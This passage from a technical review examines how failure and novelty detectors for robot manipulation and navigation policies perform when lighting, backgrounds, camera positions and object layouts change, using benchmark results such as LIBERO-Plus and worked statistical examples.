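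VFD and its rivals leave the deployed policy as it is. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, instead retrain a policy so that its embedding contains as little as possible that has no bearing on the action. Their policies steer a robot by camera images, and the researchers add two small layers that turn the embedding z into a probability distribution. Training maximises

log p(a | z) − β · KL(q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I))

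averaged over the demonstrations. The first term rewards predicting the demonstrated action a from z. The second penalises the distribution q(z | o) for departing from a standard Gaussian, which makes it costly to carry information about the observation o. The number β sets the balance, so the network should keep only the details that help it choose an action.

While the robot drives, the same KL divergence is used as the novelty score. Familiar images should give embeddings near the Gaussian, and unfamiliar ones embeddings further away. The score measures novelty rather than indecision, but it rests on the same premise that novelty matters only where it affects the action. Grad-CAM then traces the score back to the parts of the image that raised it, so the robot can turn away from an obstacle on one side, retrace its path or, after several failed attempts, call for help.

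Wang and colleagues recorded 180 ten-second test drives, half of them normal and half ending in a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or a sudden obstacle. Half of all the drives took place in new surroundings, which makes this a fair test of how detectors handle harmless novelty. The better of their two policies distinguished normal drives from failures more accurately than autoencoders, a normalizing flow and random network distillation. In some scenes, though, nearby chairs and tables caused it to raise alarms too early.

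In 20 trials of each type of failure on a real four-legged robot, the detector caught every camera failure and blocked path and 90% of the sudden obstacles. The robot then recovered, or correctly asked for help, in 75% to 100% of trials, depending on the type of failure. It also completed a 300-metre route through a building and a park without human help. The retraining did little if any harm to ordinary driving, where the success rate stayed at 90% in one task and fell from 90% to 80% in another.

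### Policies that are confidently wrong

The main objection to this view is that a policy can be certain and wrong. Agia and colleagues give the example of a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Its successive plans are consistent and its possible plans form one tight cluster, so neither STAC nor entropy detects the error. The policy may likewise have low uncertainty about a grip that will slip on the wet mug.

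Such failures are a particular concern with general-purpose policies. Römer and colleagues (2026) write that these policies tend to carry out erratic actions confidently in unfamiliar conditions, and Lee and Har cite evidence that they sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat a memorised movement. Lee and Har's own results may include an example. In the group of tasks where variance had an AUROC of 0.48, the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs. Action-chunk entropy had an AUROC of 0.43 in that group, so failed runs tended to have slightly lower entropy than successful ones.

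Agia and colleagues accept the objection and add a second detector to STAC, calling the combined system *Sentinel*. The second detector is a vision-language model that classifies whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC caught 44% of the failures and Sentinel caught 93%, though Sentinel's false-alarm rate was 7% higher. On the real chair-pushing robot, STAC caught eight of ten failures and Sentinel caught all ten.

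The second detector is slow and recognises a failure only after something has gone wrong. GPT-4o, one of the models Agia and colleagues used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond. They consider this delay acceptable because a robot that is making no progress, but not behaving erratically, rarely needs to be stopped at once. That is true of a robot that has stalled, but less true of one that is confidently pouring water beside the glass.

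The objection applies more strongly to FIPER than to entropy alone, because FIPER raises no alarm whenever the plans are definite, even if the scene is highly unusual. Römer and colleagues (2025) reply with evidence that FIPER caught about nine in ten failures, so most failures in their five tasks must have involved both novelty and scattered plans. However, they tested only policies trained for a single task and left general-purpose policies to future work.

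VFD is better in principle because its score is high when the two copies disagree, even if each is certain about its own action. Lee and Har use the same idea but make the copies by adding small random changes to the weights of π0.5. In the group of tasks where entropy failed, this raised the AUROC to 0.64 and the balanced accuracy to 61%, but the detector was still weak.

Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. VFD's two copies start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same demonstrations. If those demonstrations link a camera viewpoint to a task, as in the experiment of Xing and colleagues, both copies may learn the same shortcut and carry out the same wrong task. InFeR avoids part of the problem because its score does not depend on how definite the action is, so it still raises an alarm when a policy steers confidently on a black image. But its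 training rewards any feature that helps predict the demonstrated action, including shortcuts.

*CalVLA* (2026) traces confident errors to the fact that these policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which never teaches a robot whether its behaviour will succeed. It may therefore continue just as confidently after a missed grasp. The proposed remedy is to train the policy further on the outcomes of its own attempts, so that the probabilities it assigns to its actions reflect the chance of success. This addresses the objection more directly than a second copy does, but someone must record which attempts succeeded. Avoiding the need for such records was one of the main reasons for relying on the policy's uncertainty.

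## Do changes of colour, lighting and texture leave performance unchanged?

The dispute over alarms matters most for changes that have nothing to do with the task, such as a new wall colour. If such changes never hurt performance, every alarm they set off would be false on the cost-based view. In simulation tests from 2025 and 2026, many current policies lose only a few percentage points of success when the light or background changes. But some lose far more, and coloured lamps caused clear losses on a real robot.

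### Ten policies under seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks, such as pushing a plate to the front of a stove. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered 40 of these tasks in seven ways and tested ten vision-language-action models on them. Römer and colleagues later used the same benchmark to test their disagreement detector.

Two of the seven kinds of change affect only the scene's appearance. Lighting changes alter the lamp's colour or direction, the gloss on surfaces, or whether objects cast shadows. Background changes replace the texture of the walls, table or floor. The other five kinds move the main camera, start the arm in a different pose, move or add objects, reword the instruction, or degrade the image with blur or fog. The researchers generated 2,000 altered tasks of each kind. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the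 ten policies.

| Policy | Unchanged | Light | Background | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

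Averaged over all ten policies, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points when the background changed and by 30 when the lighting changed, compared with 62 when the camera was moved and 60 when the starting pose changed. Changes of appearance therefore did less harm on average, but the drops were still large. This ranking depends partly on how large the researchers made each change. For example, they moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, which can't be compared with a red lamp on any common scale.

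Policies varied widely around these averages. Changes in lighting lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%, but lowered that of OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA, only from 97.1% to 85.8%.

### What a wrist camera contributes

Fei and colleagues attribute much of this difference to a camera on the robot's wrist, which only some of the policies use. It views the object from close up, so a new lamp changes its image less than that of the main camera, which views the whole scene. To test this, they replaced camera images with black frames for three policies that had coped well with changed light. Success fell to nearly zero when both views were black, but the policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs when only the main view was black.

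This shows that the wrist camera alone is enough for many runs, but not that it protects a policy from changes in lighting. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT give more direct evidence. Under changed light, the version without a wrist camera lost 27.1 points and the version with one lost 11.3. Under blur and fog, the version without one lost 43.9 points and the version with one lost 20.4. Under a changed background, the version without a wrist camera lost slightly less (2.8 points against 4.7), so the camera doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT copes with new textures.

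The wrist camera doesn't fully explain OpenVLA-OFT's robustness to lighting changes either. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT lost 27.1 points, while OpenVLA, which also relies on the main camera alone, lost 72.1. Something else about OpenVLA-OFT must help, perhaps the way it learns and produces its actions.

A policy can also tolerate background changes because it reaches for a remembered place, in which case it will fail when the target is moved. When Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, the performance of π0, UniVLA and three other policies fell only slightly. When they moved the target object instead, success dropped sharply. They conclude that the policies had partly memorised where the target usually stands.

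A small loss under reworded instructions can also be misleading, because the policy may have learned what to ignore or may be ignoring too much. Rephrasing the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 points, but this doesn't show that it understands language well. On one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all, and when the instruction named a different object, success fell almost to zero. The policy usually went for the original object.

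### Newer policies in simulation

Policies released since then cope much better with new lighting. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on the final version of LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 altered tasks, and repeated the whole test three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean success rates in percent.

| Policy | Unchanged | Light | Background | Moved camera |
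|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 70.6 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 57.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 40.2 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 64.4 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 44.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 98.5 | 84.9 | 72.7 |

The six policies averaged 95.4% under changed lighting, two points below their average on unchanged tasks. Two of them scored slightly higher with the changed lighting. Moving the camera reduced the average to 58.3%.

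The effect of changing the background varied more between policies. Four lost between 1 and 8 points, but Cosmos Policy lost about 13 and FastWAM about 30. FastWAM lost only about 2 points under changed light, so even for a single policy, changes of appearance can't be called harmless or harmful as a group. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are the only two of the six built on video-prediction models, but Wang and colleagues warn against attributing the larger losses to this design, because the policies also differ in size and training data. They consider only the results for π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM well enough documented for strict comparison.

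The policy w²VLA shows an even sharper contrast between appearance and geometry. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents the policy, which is designed to process the target object's location separately from the skill to perform on it. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate of 88.6% fell by 1.6 points when the lighting changed, by 1.1 points when the background changed, and by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.

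Tsagkas and colleagues trace the collapse to how the policy receives the target's location, as a heatmap over the camera image. The policy learns which movement goes with each place in the image. After the camera moves, the same place in the image corresponds to a different place on the table, so the arm goes to the wrong spot.

w²VLA's small losses under new light and textures are less impressive than they look, because in this test the researchers took the object locations from the simulator instead of having a network find them in the image. They did this because some simulated objects don't resemble their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). Changes in lighting can't affect locations that come from the simulator. OTTER, a policy of similar size without this help, lost between 4.6 and 8.6 points under new light and backgrounds, depending on its version.

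The evidence is firmer for π0.5, because Tsagkas and colleagues also list results from a separate evaluation that are within a point of those in the table. In that evaluation, π0.5 scored 96.1% under changed light and 95.2% under a changed background.

### Coloured lamps on a real robot

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, tested lighting changes on a real two-armed robot. Their policy, ThinkingVLA, predicts an image of the scene a moment later and then works out the movements that lead there. They trained it on 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks and ran each task 20 times under standard light. They then lit the workspace with a blue, red, pink, green or warm white lamp and ran each task five times per colour. The table gives ThinkingVLA's success rates.

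| Task | Standard light (20 runs) | Coloured lamps (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Place two cubes at their targets | 85% | 80% |
| Hang a cup on a rack | 90% | 68% |
| Set out a plate and bread, then pour water | 70% | 52% |
| Complete a sum with digit blocks | 90% | 68% |
| Spell a word with letter blocks | 90% | 48% |

The largest loss was on the letter blocks, which the robot can only tell apart by their appearance. Lu and colleagues report that all four policies dropped notably on both the letter and the digit task. ThinkingVLA lost almost nothing on the first task, where the cubes have distinct shapes that a coloured lamp leaves intact. When a task depends on reading letters, a lamp that changes their colours interferes with information the robot needs. The lamp's colour is still goal-irrelevant, because the right movements are the same under any lamp.

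ThinkingVLA also did worse at hanging the cup, even though its demonstrations included cups of several colours. This suggests that difficulty in telling objects apart is not the only cause, but with so few runs the drop may be chance. If the lamps made no difference, a fall at least as large as the one observed, from 18 successes in 20 runs to 17 in 25, would occur about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for the fall on the letter blocks. Over all five tasks, success fell from 85% of 100 runs to 63% of 125, which is very unlikely to be chance.

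π0.5 lost nothing under changed light in simulation, but under coloured lamps on the real robot it fell from 80% to 56% on the digit blocks and from 60% to 28% on the breakfast task. The comparison isn't exact, because each team tuned the model on its own demonstrations. The lamps were also a severe test, since each one tinted the whole workspace, whereas some of the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus are as mild as removing the shadows. Still, a robot in a home may well have to work under a coloured lamp, and the simulated average would have been a poor guide to its performance there.

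Tsagkas and colleagues tested another seemingly harmless change on a real arm by placing three to five extra objects around the target. The policy's score, which gives points for reaching the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task, fell by about 17 percentage points on tasks it was trained on. The policy located the target correctly but then closed the gripper imprecisely, sometimes in mid-air.

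### What makes a policy indifferent to appearance

The surest way to stop colour from affecting a policy is to withhold it, as Farid and colleagues did by giving their mug policy only a depth map. Newer policies do this too. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) controls a two-armed robot using its joint positions and a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points that marks the visible surfaces. The network uses only the coordinates of each point, so repainting the wall cannot affect it. But such a policy cannot do tasks that depend on colour or print, such as sorting blocks by colour or telling a printed 6 from a printed 8. A depth sensor can also misread shiny or transparent surfaces, so a change of material may still hurt performance.

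A policy that does receive colour can learn to disregard it where it doesn't matter. One common technique is *augmentation*, which alters the training images, for example by shifting their colours, while leaving the demonstrated actions as they were. The network then has to produce the same movement for several versions of the same scene. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, build a more demanding form of this into the training of π0 and OpenVLA:

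1. Take an observation from the demonstrations and alter it in a way that should not change the correct action, such as adding noise, shifting the colours or changing the light.
2. Penalise the policy if its action for the altered observation differs from its action for the original.
3. Choose which alteration to practise next with an algorithm that favours those doing the most damage but keeps trying the others, in case they have become worse.

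This and a similar defence against errors in the robot's movements together raised π0's success rate by an average of 12.6 points over 17 kinds of disturbance in simulation, and OpenVLA's by 10.4 points. On a real arm, under four kinds of disturbance, the new policy beat π0 by 30 points when both had 100 demonstrations. These averages include disturbances to the instructions and the arm's movements, so they don't isolate the gain for colour and light.

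The method depends on someone correctly judging which changes leave the right action the same. Training with shifted colours makes sense for a robot that lifts mugs, but if a robot sorts red blocks from orange ones, large colour shifts would teach it to ignore the one feature that determines where each block goes.

Augmentation may also explain why ThinkingVLA did better than the other policies under the coloured lamps. Lu and colleagues trained the part that predicts the next image on augmented data, and they suggest its predictions give the rest of the policy more stable images to work from. The evidence is weak, because UP-VLA, which also predicts images, failed all 50 runs on the breakfast and digit tasks under the lamps.

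Engineers can also vary the scenes themselves. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's demonstrations with new lighting, textures, camera positions, levels of image noise and added objects. They kept more than 20,000 successful runs, reworded the instructions for some, and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on this data.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
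| Blur and fog | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Moved camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| New starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The gain for camera position was by far the largest, so the sensitivity to a moved camera in the earlier tests came at least partly from the training data. The policy had little room to improve on changes of light and background. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success from new poses stayed low. The camera test was somewhat easy, because the camera angles in the new data differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. After such training, a moved camera is hardly a distribution shift.

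Another approach edits the image before the policy receives it. BYOVLA, an earlier method that Guo and colleagues tested, finds irrelevant parts of the scene that the policy is sensitive to and paints over them. It raised success by 22.3 points when the camera had dead pixels, but by only 4.0 points on average across all the visual disturbances, and it didn't help with non-visual ones.

### How far "unchanged" is justified

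A small drop in success rate can mean a large relative increase in failures. When the background changed, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 92.4%, so its failure rate rose 2.6-fold, from 2.9% to 7.6%. Under changed light, failures became almost five times as common. Both shifts are harmful under the cost-based rule, although a tolerance of five percentage points would classify the new background as harmless.

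The averages also depend on the mix of mild and severe changes tested. When Fei and colleagues turned their first set of altered tasks into the final benchmark, they removed tasks that most policies could do and rebalanced the rest, which reduced the number of background tasks from 2,000 to 1,076. The version of OpenVLA-OFT that they later trained further scored 83.6% under changed backgrounds in the first set and 91.0% in the final one, even though removing easy tasks might be expected to lower every score. The rise was presumably because the rebalancing altered the mix of textures. The choice of test tasks alone therefore shifted the score by about seven points, which is more than many of the drops in question.

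Two changes that do little harm separately may do more together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and compared the results with what they would expect if the effects were independent. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative when

s₁₁ < (s₁₀ × s₀₁) / s₀₀

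Suppose a policy always succeeds in unchanged scenes, and that a new lamp and a new wall colour each reduce its success rate to 90%. If the two effects were independent, the policy would succeed 81% of the time with both changes. The researchers consistently found lower success rates than independence predicts. A robot in a new home faces new lamps, walls and tables at once, so testing one change at a time probably understates the risk.

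Finally, the number of runs limits how small a drop a test can detect. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ with a 5% risk of declaring a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For success rates of 95% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs under the old conditions and 430 under the new ones. At two minutes per run, including resetting the scene, the comparison takes almost 29 hours of robot time.

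Tests on real robots rarely include nearly enough runs to show that performance is unchanged. If a policy's true success rate falls from 95% to 90%, a test with 20 runs in each condition will show no drop about 39% of the time. Even a fall from 90% to 65% takes about 40 runs in each condition to detect reliably, roughly twice as many as Lu and colleagues had for each task.

Simulation makes large tests easier to run, which reduces sampling error but doesn't eliminate it. The final version of LIBERO-Plus has 1,142 lighting tasks. If Tsagkas and colleagues ran w²VLA once on each, its success rate under changed light is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The true loss could therefore be zero or more than three points, although the measured loss was 1.6. The three repetitions in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* use the same set of tasks, so they show how much a score varies between attempts,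 but not how much it would vary with other lamps or textures.

Failing to detect a drop also doesn't show that there is none. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 95% both before and after someone repaints the wall. An engineer would need about 235 runs with each colour to have an 80% chance of showing that any drop is smaller than five percentage points, with a 5% risk of wrongly reaching that conclusion. The result would hold only for that policy and those two colours.

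## Why generic detectors raise alarms on harmless shifts, and how often

In simulation, π0.5 works almost as well under a new lamp or against a new background as it does in the original scene, so a detector should rarely raise an alarm in those cases. Generic detectors often do, because their scores include every change that reaches the point where they measure, even if the rest of the policy filters it out.

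### One large change that the policy ignores

Suppose the mug arm's encoder reduces each image to two numbers, the mug's position p and the scene's brightness b. In training, both follow a standard normal distribution and are independent. The rest of the policy computes the action from p alone. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

M² = p² + b²

M² exceeds 5.99 on 5% of familiar images, so an engineer who accepts that false alarm rate sets the threshold for M at √5.99, or about 2.45.

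Someone then installs a stronger lamp, which raises every b by 5. The mugs stand where they always did, so the arm makes the same movements and drops mugs no more often. But M² is now p² + (b + 5)², which averages 27 instead of 2 and exceeds the threshold on 99.6% of images.

A detector that measured only p would raise an alarm on 5% of images under either lamp. The engineer would have to know that the policy ignores b to build it, and can't learn this from the training embeddings, because p and b have exactly the same distribution there.

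Raising the threshold is a poor solution. The engineer would have to raise it to about 6.7 to leave 95% of images under the new lamp unflagged. A mug under the old lamp could then be more than six standard deviations from its average position without triggering an alarm.

Mahalanobis distance would have the same problem if the encoder merely weakened the brightness signal. If b were a hundredth of its original size, the distance would be the same, because it measures each number relative to its spread in training. Nearest-neighbour distance would hardly be affected by the weakened signal, but it has the same problem at the original scale. The highest b among 1,000 training images would be about 3.2, so an image with b = 5 would be at least 1.8 from its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.05 for a typical familiar image.

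### Many small changes that add up

A harmless change can also trigger an alarm by shifting many numbers slightly. Suppose the embedding contains the mug's position and 100 other numbers that the policy ignores, all independent and standard normal in training. A new lamp shifts each of the 100 by 0.5. A detector that measured one of them, with a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar images, would raise an alarm on about 8% of images under the new lamp.

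The 100 small shifts raise the average of M² by 100 × 0.5² = 25, as much as the single shift of 5 did. The 95% threshold for M² is now about 125.5 and the average of M² is 126, so the detector raises an alarm on about half of all images, although the policy's actions are the same as before.

More generally, if d ignored numbers each shift by δ, the average of M² rises by dδ². Its standard deviation on familiar images is about √(2d). The rise, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

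dδ² / √(2d) = δ² √(d/2)

This grows with the square root of d. If 1,000 ignored numbers each shifted by 0.5, the detector would flag almost every image. The numbers in a real embedding are correlated, so they have the effect of a smaller number of independent ones, but current policies have very large embeddings.

A lamp also stays on for the whole run, which gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm. Suppose a run has ten independent moments, and the engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar runs exceed it at any point. The 100 small shifts would then trigger an alarm in about 87% of runs. Real moments are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

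The ignored numbers can also hide a harmful change. Suppose the lamp hasn't changed, but the mugs have moved by two standard deviations to a place where the arm often drops them. A detector that measured only position would flag 52% of images. If it also measured the 100 ignored numbers, it would flag only 9%, because their ordinary variation would mask the change in position.

### What makes an image probable

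Some detectors use a generative model to estimate how probable an image is and flag improbable ones. But this estimate can depend mostly on features that have little to do with what the image contains. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They showed that for one type of normalizing flow, this would happen whatever the network's weights were. They concluded that the models they tested seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than the meaning of an image.

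*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the same pattern for other pairs of datasets, particularly when the new images are simpler than the training images. To see how this can happen, suppose an image x consists of 100 independent standard normal values. Its log-likelihood is a constant minus ½‖x‖². For a typical image, ‖x‖² is about 100, so the log-likelihood is about 50 below its maximum. A uniform grey image, with every value at 0, reaches the maximum, so a detector that flags only low likelihoods would never flag it, even though hardly any training image resembles it.

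Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identified the image background as one cause of detector errors. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing on a plain background, and tested it on handwritten digits. The log-likelihood correlated strongly (0.85) with the proportion of the image that was background. The AUROC, here the chance that the model assigns a random digit a lower likelihood than a random garment, was 0.091, so the digit usually received the higher likelihood.

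Their remedy is to train a second model on randomly altered images, so that it learns mainly the background, and to subtract its log-likelihood:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels out. This raised the AUROC on the clothing and digits from 0.091 to 0.996.

Later work found that the correction isn't reliable in general. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà et al., 2019) objects that it requires extra training and depends on the two models capturing the background equally well, and corrects for the complexity of each image instead. *Falsehods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets both corrections as comparing the training distribution with an assumed distribution of unfamiliar images, so the results depend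 on how well that assumption fits the unfamiliar images that actually appear. According to *Resultant* (2024), subtracting the background model's log-likelihood widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images only if that model assigns a higher average log-likelihood to the unfamiliar ones. This was true for the digits but isn't guaranteed for other data.

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) describes two other lines of research. One flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. The other attributes detection failures to errors in the models' estimates rather than to the use of likelihood itself.

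None of this work examines what information a robot needs for its task. Even a perfect separation of background from foreground would only roughly indicate which changes matter. The background matters if the instruction is to put the mug on the green table, and a mug in a new place may cause a failure even though the image still shows a mug on a table. The results for images also don't transfer directly to logpZO, which is computed on the embedding and leaves out part of the likelihood formula. But logpZO has the same basic limitation, since a rare observation may have no effect on the action.

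### Why calibration does not prevent these alarms

Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate only for runs that follow the same distribution as the calibration runs. Even a harmless shift changes that distribution, so the limit no longer applies. In the two-number example, the engineer correctly set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the new lamp raised the rate to 99.6%.

Adding runs under the new lamp to the calibration set helps, but the guarantee still covers only the average false-alarm rate over all the runs in the set. Suppose one calibration run in ten took place under the new lamp, and the engineer tolerates false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The detector could flag every run under the new lamp and none under the old one without exceeding the limit. To limit false alarms under each lamp, the engineer would need a separate threshold for each and enough successful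 runs to set it, and would have to do the same for a third lamp.

In their study of velocity-field disagreement (VFD), Römer and colleagues (2026) calibrated each detector by setting its threshold at the 90th percentile of the peak scores in successful runs, which should leave about 90% of such runs unflagged. When they tested the detectors on pushing a T-shaped object under the same conditions, the true-negative rate (TNR) was 87% for logpZO and 86% for random network distillation (RND), close to the intended figure. Both detectors did far worse in tests with altered conditions.

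### A drone among four obstacles

Farid and colleagues tested two generic detectors on a shift they had confirmed to be harmless. A drone flew among four randomly placed obstacles, and its expected cost was within 0.02 of the cost in training. Each detector classified sets of ten environments. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the sets and MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

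Both generic scores are computed from the policy's output, so a score taken after the embedding can still raise false alarms. They also flagged environments much easier than those in training, with an expected cost 0.3 lower. Maximum softmax probability may have raised these alarms because an easy environment offers several good options. If only one of four manoeuvres avoids the obstacles, the network may give it a probability of 90%, but if all four do, each may get 25%. The highest probability then falls sharply, although the drone could safely choose any of them. This would not explain the alarms from MaxLogit, which can stay high when several options are good.

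Some of the alarms may have come from the thresholds rather than the change in obstacles, since both generic detectors exceeded the permitted false-positive rate even in new environments from the training distribution.

The 0.1% figure partly reflects how conservative the cost-based detectors are with only ten flights. Under shifts that raised the cost slightly, the generic detectors flagged more sets than the cost-based ones. This is weak evidence that the generic detectors can detect harm, since they also flagged nearly every set under a harmless shift.

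The experiment shows that generic detectors can raise alarms when the policy's performance is unchanged. But the shift was in the number and arrangement of obstacles, and the policy received only depth images, so the experiment doesn't show how these detectors respond to new colours or lighting.

### New shapes, sizes and positions

In Römer and colleagues' (2025) tests of FIPER, PCA-kmeans had an average true negative rate (TNR) of only 24%, so it flagged about three in four successful runs. The average covers thresholds that should have limited false alarms in familiar conditions to between 1% and 10%. The test runs included familiar conditions as well as changes in the objects' shape, size or position, so the TNR under the changes alone may have been lower. The tests did not include changes in colour or lighting.

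Detectors raised more false alarms when they evaluated each moment separately. In one comparison, a detector that did this flagged most successful runs. Summing the scores over a window of recent moments greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

FIPER also avoided many false alarms by requiring the policy's plans to be scattered, as measured by an entropy score. With the same type of threshold, the TNR was 65% when both the novelty and entropy scores had to be high, and 5% when either was enough. With a constant threshold, it was 87% and 43%. The version that needed only one high score wasn't purely generic, since it also raised alarms for high entropy alone, but the comparison shows how many false alarms a second condition can prevent.

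### New lamps, backgrounds and camera positions

The most direct evidence on changes of appearance comes from Römer and colleagues (2026), who tested five detectors on LIBERO-Plus. The policy was SmolVLA, a 550-million-parameter vision-language-action model. The researchers set the detectors' thresholds in unaltered scenes, then recorded 300 runs for each kind of change. The table gives the policy's success rate and each detector's TNR.

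| Change | Policy's success rate | logpZO | RND | STAC | Entropy | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 27% | 29% | 79% | 68% | 66% |
| Background | 55% | 33% | 33% | 78% | 73% | 60% |
| Moved camera | 34% | 32% | 22% | 63% | 74% | 54% |
| Image noise | 37% | 31% | 33% | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| New starting pose | 39% | 49% | 46% | 73% | 80% | 65% |
| New object layout | 64% | 50% | 43% | 77% | 84% | 77% |

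Under changed light, the two generic detectors, logpZO and RND, flagged more than 70% of the successful runs. Their thresholds were meant to flag only about 10% of successful runs in familiar scenes. When the researchers retrained the policies with different random seeds, the results for changed light varied considerably, but the generic detectors still performed far worse than the others. The results for changed backgrounds hardly varied.

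The generic detectors also caught nearly every failure under both changes, but they did so by flagging most runs. At a success rate of 60%, the 300 runs under changed light include about 180 successes and 120 failures. logpZO would flag about 251 of these runs, including all 120 failures and about 131 successes, so more than half of its alarms would be false. VFD would catch about 113 failures and raise about 61 false alarms.

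The timing of the alarms suggests that the generic detectors were reacting to the scene. In failed runs with changed light or backgrounds, their first alarm came on average 10% to 18% of the way through the maximum run length, while VFD's came about a third of the way through. A new lamp or wall is visible from the first image, but the policy may not have to make a difficult movement until later.

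These were false alarms for individual runs, but the shifts did make the policy less reliable. SmolVLA succeeded in 79% of runs in the unaltered scenes, compared with 60% under changed light and 55% with changed backgrounds. An operator checking whether new lighting had made the policy less reliable would have been right to take the alarms seriously. The table therefore doesn't directly show how often the detectors would raise an alarm if a change of appearance left the success rate unchanged. It does show that they could not distinguish most successful runs from failed ones.

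VFD raised far fewer false alarms than the generic detectors. STAC and entropy, which also measure the policy's planned actions, had a higher TNR than VFD under changes of light and background, but they missed more failures. Under changed light, STAC caught 59% of failures, entropy 84% and VFD 94%.

VFD did worst when the camera moved, with false alarms in 46% of successful runs. Two copies of a policy can disagree about an action even when either version would work, for example if one closes the gripper slightly further to the left. Some of these alarms may also have been reasonable at the time, because the policy succeeded in only 34% of runs with a moved camera. If every run had the same 34% chance of success, it would be reasonable to flag all of them, and the detector's TNR would be zero. A low TNR is therefore clearer evidence of a fault in the detector under changed light, where most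 runs succeeded, than after a camera move.

### Extra objects on a real table

Römer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they added unfamiliar objects to the background of their three real-arm tasks. The arm succeeded in 85 of 152 runs. The average TNR over the three tasks was 49% for logpZO, 40% for RND and 87% for VFD, or roughly 43, 51 and 11 false alarms in the 85 successful runs.

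However, the generic detectors caught more failures. RND flagged 98% of failed runs and logpZO 90%, compared with 60% for VFD. On the drawer task, logpZO also had a higher balanced accuracy than VFD, 71% against 60%. But while logpZO left 69% of successful runs unflagged on that task, it left only 36% unflagged on the stacking task, so a detector's TNR on one task does not reliably predict its TNR on another.

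The study's averages over all its experiments make the generic detectors look better than they were under shift. The average TNR was 58% for logpZO, 54% for RND and 81% for VFD, but a third of the weight goes to the T-pushing task, where the conditions were the same as in calibration. Without that task, the averages are about 43%, 38% and 77%.

### Why measuring in the embedding helps only partly

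In these tests, PCA-kmeans, logpZO and RND all measured shift in the policy's embedding, and they still raised many false alarms. Using the embedding helps somewhat, because detectors can't react to irrelevant variation that the encoder has discarded. But ordinary training rewards a policy for matching the demonstrated actions, which does little to make the encoder discard everything the action doesn't depend on. If all the demonstrations took place under one lamp, an encoder that records the lamp's colour can do just as well as one that doesn't.

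Some features that a general-purpose policy needs for one task are also irrelevant to another. One instruction for the real arm was to stack the orange bowl on the other bowls. The policy can follow that instruction only if the encoder preserves colour, but colour may not matter when the arm puts a brick in a drawer. A detector that measures the whole embedding includes colour in both cases.

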